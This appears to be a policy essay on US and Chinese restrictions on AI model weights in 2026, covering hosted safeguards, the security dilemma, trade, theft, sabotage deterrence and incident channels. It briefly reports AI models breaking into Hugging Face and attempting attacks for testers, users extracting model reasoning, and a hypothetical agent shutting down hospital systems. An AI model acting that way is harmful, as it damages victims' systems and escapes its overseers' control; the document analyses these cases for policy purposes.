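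Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee that safeguards work. Kimi K3 attempted attacks for the British and American testers while its weights were still private, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face also had unpublished weights. But hosted safeguards do have some effect, since the filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigators would also have blocked an attacker who sent the same material. Restricting a model's weights therefore reduces misuse only if its hosted version has good safeguards and no open model of similar ability is available. If Beijing held back the weights of a model like Kimi K3 but left its API open with weak safeguards, attackers and evaluators who only need to prompt it would lose little, but interpretability researchers, who need the weights, could no longer study it.

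The damage to research depends mostly on where a government sets the threshold. China's size test starts at 2 trillion parameters, about thirty times the size of the largest models that most of the CSET papers used. A rule limited to the very largest and most capable models would leave nearly all the research that CSET counted unaffected, while covering the models that could do the most harm. It would mainly prevent research on whether those models' safeguards can resist removal, which requires the weights. A government could lend copies to vetted researchers in a secure building, but it would be very unlikely to lend them to a rival's laboratory, so each country's researchers could run these tests only on their own side's strongest models.

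## Does mutual restriction make the rivalry more stable or less?

If the United States and China each restrict weights without consulting the other, their rivalry will probably become slightly less stable, mainly because each government will know less about what the other's models can do. Restrictions they agree on could make it somewhat more stable.

Stability can mean two things here. In a crisis, over days or weeks, a rivalry is stable if neither government gains by acting first or in a hurry. Over several years, it is stable if neither feels it has to build faster or skimp on safety to keep up. A hotline between two leaders, for example, may help prevent a war without slowing an arms race.

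### Why restriction might calm the rivalry

The most common argument for stability starts from a danger that both countries face:

1. Criminals or terrorists with a strong hacking model could do great damage in either country.
2. Withholding the weights keeps the model away from them.
3. So each country benefits when the other withholds its most dangerous models, and has no reason to treat this as hostile.

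Both governments say they want to reduce the risks of AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the new AI talks with China as a way to "guard against shared risks", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's ministries said their draft list was meant to stop AI from escaping control or spreading improperly.

But withholding a model works only until somebody publishes an equivalent. From April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. When Anthropic tested both, Mythos Preview completed a working attack in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50, EconoTimes reported. One side's restraint had therefore kept that level of skill away from criminals for less than five months. If Beijing had also blocked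 the release of GLM-5.3, the delay would have lasted until a developer elsewhere caught up, and few others can train such a model.

A related argument is that slowing the spread of strong models gives defenders more time to find and fix flaws in their software. This work takes months, so a delay helps defenders if they get the model before attackers do. Anthropic's arrangement gave the organisations it chose this early access, but a blanket restriction would keep the model from defenders too.

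The restrictions also delay third parties, but they don't slow the two rivals. AsiaOne reported that the abilities of models like Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions.

The last argument for stability is that a restriction gives a government something to bargain with. Because the restriction hurts the rival, the government can offer to lift it in return for a concession, as happened in the 2025 deals over chips and magnets. However, a measure kept for bargaining tends to gain supporters at home. In 1973 Henry Kissinger helped save an American cruise missile programme, partly to have something to give up in arms talks with the Soviet Union. The armed forces then came to value the missiles, which made the programme hard to give up.

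This argument also conflicts with the one about criminals. If Beijing lifted its proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology in return for chip sales, criminals might get the tools the ban was supposed to keep from them. A government can only trade away a control it can do without. Beijing could bargain over ordinary licences for large models, but trading away the malicious-code ban would cast doubt on its safety reasons for the whole list.

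### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz gave the name "security dilemma" to a problem between states that may not want to harm each other. Applied to weights, the argument runs:

1. A government can't be sure why its rival is withholding a model.
2. A model withheld for safety is also available to the rival's own hackers and armed forces.
3. A government that fears the worst will withhold more of its own models and build stronger ones faster.
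4. So each side's caution makes the other feel less secure, and the rivalry gets worse even if both were only being careful.

Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the security dilemma is severe when attacking is easier than defending, or when outsiders can't tell a defensive step from an offensive one. He considered the situation most dangerous when both are true.

Withholding a hacking model may make the rivalry less stable. The government's own agencies may be able to use the model, while the rival's defenders can't test their systems against it. Outsiders can't tell whether the government is keeping a weapon from criminals or keeping it for itself. The danger is limited because neither side's advantage lasts long. According to EconoTimes, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American models at hacking.

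There were several signs of the dilemma in 2026:

| Measure | How its authors explained it | How others read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American interest in AI talks | Reducing shared risks and preventing misunderstandings | Chinese state media and commentators: Washington fears that Beijing is gaining the upper hand |
| Reported American plans to ban Chinese models, July | Security | Chinese experts: anxiety about a lost technological monopoly |
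| China's draft list, October | Routine, aimed at no country, meant to prevent misuse | An industry analyst: a response to Western demands for sovereignty over technology |

The Chinese interpretation of the talks comes from Asia Times (2026), and the interpretation of the reported ban comes from Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026). Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia gave the view of the draft list in PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). American officials also presented their measures as protective. Jacob Helberg, the architect of the American-led technology supply chain partnership Pax Silica, said the June curbs on Anthropic's models were designed to keep infrastructure safe (The Star, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, 2026).

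Commentators don't set Chinese policy, and Beijing agreed to the talks that they had attributed to American fear. Bessent's remarks about the race are better evidence of the dilemma. In June he called China getting ahead America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In November he said that keeping a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If a government thinks it is safe only while it leads, it will see any progress by its rival as a threat, whatever the rival intends.

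A government can make a restriction look less hostile by saying exactly what it covers and why. China's draft did this better than the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic. The Chinese ministries published their categories, gave reasons and invited comments for a month, while the department did not publish its letter.

### Expectations of trade

Political scientists have long argued about whether trade prevents war. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that countries that trade more with each other fight less, while Katherine Barbieri found that heavily interdependent pairs fight more. In 1996 Dale Copeland proposed a theory that could explain both results. A country that depends on trade will keep the peace if it expects the trade to continue, but it may attack if it expects to be cut off. The argument has four steps:

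1. A country that depends on foreign goods gains while trade continues and suffers if it stops.
2. If the country's leaders expect trade to stop, they expect to become weaker.
3. Leaders who expect to become weaker have a reason to act while they are still strong.
4. So restrictions that lower expectations of trade make conflict more likely, even before any trade stops.

Copeland's standard example is Japan in 1941. Japan bought roughly four fifths of its oil from the United States and had at most two years' supply in reserve. In July the American government froze Japanese assets, which in practice ended the oil trade. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a little over four months later. Its long war in China was also a cause. Copeland's critics note that it is hard to establish what leaders expected.

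A simple version of the theory gives trade an expected value:

p × B − (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that trade continues, B is the gain from trade, and C is the loss from being cut off after coming to depend on it. In an invented example, B is 10 and C is 20 for something vital, such as advanced chips, while B is 2 and C is 1 for weights. C is small for weights because a user who is cut off keeps the models already downloaded.

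| Chance that trade continues | Value of the chip trade | Value of the trade in weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9 − 2 = 7 | 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7 |
| 50% | 5 − 10 = −5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 0% | −20 | −1 |

With chips, a fall in confidence from 90% to 50% turns a valuable relationship into one that a government might want to escape. With weights, the worst case is a small loss. China has even less at stake than the table suggests, because it gets almost no frontier weights from the United States. Either country seems unlikely to go to war over models such as Kimi or Qwen.

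A dispute over weights could still do harm if governments took it as a sign that the truce on chips and minerals was about to end. Bessent warned in June that the United States would retaliate against any attempt to weaponise supply chains. The truce runs only to 10 January 2027, so neither side can count on trade continuing for long. If expecting trade to end does make war more likely, the danger is greatest over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. If Beijing were sure that it would never again get those chips, it would lose less from a war that destroyed the factories.

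#### What happens once dependence ends

According to an older argument, dependence on a rival restrains governments, so removing it makes them bolder. China would have more to lose from a conflict if its AI companies still needed American chips, as would the United States if its start-ups still needed Chinese weights.

Both governments are deliberately reducing their dependence on each other. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could buy with licences because China wanted to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Asia Times reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American curbs would only push China towards self-sufficiency. The House chairmen's report on Chinese models calls for the United States to reduce its dependence on China.

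Copeland's theory gives a different answer about the end of this process, because a fully independent country has lost a reason for restraint but also no longer fears being cut off. On his view, the dangerous period comes before that, when a country still needs the goods and expects to lose them. China is in that position with chips now, but neither country is in it with weights, so becoming independent there removes only a small restraint.

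### Guesswork and theft

Closed models make it harder for each country to judge how strong the other is. The argument is that a government that can't measure its rival's progress will plan for the worst and therefore build faster.

There is good historical evidence for this. In the late 1950s, American politicians and some intelligence estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful. By then the United States had committed to a large build-up, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

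Uncertainty alone can cause alarm. Suppose American analysts think their country's models are four months ahead of China's, and their errors follow a bell curve.

- If the typical error (one standard deviation) is one month, the chance that China is already ahead is practically zero.
- If the typical error is five months, the chance is about 21%.

The estimated lead is the same in both cases, but an official told of a one-in-five chance of being behind will probably ask for a faster programme.

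A halt in publishing would add less error to each government's estimates of the other's capabilities than it may seem, because a published model only shows what a company could do some weeks or months earlier. Each government is already guessing about the models that the other's laboratories have not released. American testers could still measure Chinese models through hosted access, though less precisely, and Chinese testers would see no change, because the best American models are already closed. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reported that Bessent has said Washington wants more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", though China currently has less to examine than the United States does.

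Theft is a more direct danger. A thief gains the difference between the stolen model and the best one available legally. By Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026, anyone who stole the best closed model that day would have gained 93 days over a user of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If both countries then published nothing for a year and nobody else caught up, the gain would grow to 458 days. Smaller states and criminal groups would have the most to gain, since they can't train a frontier model themselves.

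The change would be smaller for the two rivals. China's laboratories trail the American frontier, so they already have a reason to steal American weights whether or not Beijing restricts its own. American intelligence agencies would gain a new reason to steal, because they could no longer download the best Chinese models to examine them.

So far, accusations of copying have mostly led to better defences. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), in October 2026 Anthropic reported more attempts at large-scale distillation of its Claude models and stopped users from editing the conversation history in ways that had let them extract the model's reasoning. By the middle of that month, Washington had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist over distillation. Theft of the weights themselves would be more serious, and a government that discovered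 it during a dispute over Taiwan could easily see it as preparation for an attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, three Americans proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals could stabilise the race by threatening each other's AI projects. They were Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their argument was roughly this:

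1. If one state built AI far stronger than everyone else's, it could dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and either would threaten the rivals' survival.
2. Rivals can discover such a project and sabotage it. They could use hackers or insiders first, and bomb data centres as a last resort.
3. Each state knows that the others can do this.
4. So no state will make a bid for dominance.

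Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believed that something like this already existed, and wanted governments to make it safer. Governments could say in advance how they would respond to particular steps, and could build data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. They also wanted states to keep weights and chips away from terrorists, much as they do with nuclear material.

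Critics doubted most of the steps in this argument. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out that MAIM is supposed to prevent the development of weapons, which is much harder than preventing their use, as nuclear deterrence does. They also warned that attacking another great power's data centres could start a war. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued that governments would not know when a rival had crossed the line or whether sabotage would work. There is no agreed sign that a training run has become a bid for dominance, whereas a bomber or a missile launch is easy to recognise. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work without precise lines.

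The best-known case of sabotage gives the critics some support. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Iran replaced them and kept enriching. Unlike the United States and China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Keeping weights secret both helps and hinders Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The threat only makes sense if both sides keep their strongest models private, because nobody can destroy every copy of a published model. But a rival has to know about a project before it can threaten it, and the storage rules that protect weights from thieves also keep out spies.

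Even if the weights are private, a saboteur would gain little by destroying the files, because a model the size of Kimi K3 fits on one portable drive and its developer can keep a spare copy in a safe. The saboteur would have to attack the chips and power supply used for training, which is far more likely to lead to war. Mutual restriction on weights therefore does little to make Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) more credible, and the secrecy that comes with it could make a mistaken attack more likely.

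### What happened in 2026

Throughout 2026 the two governments restricted AI technology and negotiated about it at the same time.

| Date | Cooperation | Restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold government talks on AI | |
| June | | Washington's order against two Anthropic models |
| September | The leaders set up an AI dialogue and agree on a channel for AI incidents | |
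| October | | China's draft list and registration duty; Washington bars Chinese AI from civilian agencies |
| November | Agreement that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | Washington's rule on remote access to chips |

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the May agreement from a Chinese foreign ministry briefing. When Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and American accusations of AI theft.

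Trump and Xi approved the plan at the White House a few days later. The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a promise of a further exchange on AI in November. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

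China published its draft list three weeks after the summit. Washington did not treat the list as a breach of the new understanding. If it had, the dialogue would probably have stalled. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

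American officials seem to have said little about the list in public. The closest thing to a response was the remote-access rule a month later, but that rule originated separately, as a fix for a gap in the chip controls. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed it in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) as a way to protect America's lead. He called China "our foremost enemy" and did not mention the Chinese list.

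The response was probably muted for two reasons. The list still allows open releases and hosted access, so the United States loses little. American critics of Chinese AI also worry about too many Chinese models coming in, so a stricter list would have partly served their aims. The muted response therefore doesn't show how Washington would react to a Chinese restriction that hurt the United States.

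The cooperation was also limited. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the Shenzhen summit in November, he opposed global AI regulation, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

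Bessent's main AI result from Shenzhen was an agreement between both leaders that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI. Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises reduce one danger in a crisis, but neither government can check whether the other is keeping them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal to test the détente.

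### A crisis is not the same as a race

Suppose that in 2028 an AI agent shuts down the billing and records systems of an American hospital chain, and investigators find that the agent was running on a Chinese model.

Officials might discover that an attack used a Chinese AI model. If the model's weights are public, thousands of people could have used it, so officials have a reason to wait before blaming anyone. If the weights are private, the suspects are the developer, the Chinese state, a few licensed customers, and anyone who has stolen a copy. Officials would be more confident in blaming Beijing, and they would be wrong if the attacker was a thief. Mutual restriction should make such attacks rarer but each one more dangerous.

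The incident channel is designed to let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. Beijing could report a stolen model before anyone used it, though it would have to admit an embarrassing security failure.

Precedents for such a channel are mixed. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised nuclear incident. But a channel helps only if both sides use it, and in February 2023 Beijing declined a call between the American and Chinese defence ministers after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

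Over several years, restricting weights would have less effect than supporters and critics tend to suggest. The leading laboratories already keep their best models closed, and they compete on chips, staff and money. Chinese developers might move a little more slowly without the outside engineers who improve their published models. American developers would face less pressure from free models, which may slow them slightly, but they would also know less about Chinese progress. Fear of falling behind drives much of the spending, so knowing less seems more likely to speed up the race than weaker competition is to slow it.

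### How parallel controls could become agreed ones

The two governments already restrict some of the same things for some of the same reasons. To turn this overlap into an agreement, they would need a common threshold, notice of releases, a way to verify compliance, and an exemption for research.

An obvious starting point for a common threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, the figure in both Washington's abandoned rule and China's draft. But Kimi K3 probably took less than a quarter of that, so this threshold alone would miss one of the most capable open models so far. The governments could instead use compute and model size to determine which models need testing, then use the test results to decide whether to allow a release. They would have to agree on the test. Each could run it at home and share only whether the model passed, which would protect its secrets but also let it lie about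 the result. They would also have to agree on whether to restrict hosted access, which the June order covered and China's draft does not.

Washington and Beijing could agree to notify each other before model weights are released. Washington and Moscow have had a similar agreement since 1988 to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. An agreement on weights would be simple. China's draft already makes developers file before they publish, and the American framework gives officials early access to new models, so each government would only have to pass on part of what it knows. Two weeks' notice would be enough for useful work, since British and American testers needed only about a week to assess Kimi K3 before its weights came out. Neither side could veto a release, but each could start fixing the flaws that a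 new model is likely to find.

Promises about public releases are much easier to verify than promises about private copies. A developer could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later use it to confirm that a file is the one the developer declared, but not to rule out undeclared files. An agreement would be more dependable if it covered only what companies publish.

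Most academic work that needs weights uses models far below any threshold under discussion, so both governments could exempt smaller models at little risk. American law already exempts fundamental research, and the Chinese draft offers automatic licences for joint projects that use foreign resources. Each government could recognise the other's exemption, so that a researcher who has complied with one set of rules doesn't have to start again under the other.

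Such an agreement wouldn't need a treaty or a global regulator, which Trump has ruled out. Each government could apply common guidelines through its own licensing, as the nuclear suppliers do. The existing AI dialogue could draft them, but its agenda has so far covered testing, human control and incidents, not export rules. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the future of the tariff truce will compete for their attention.
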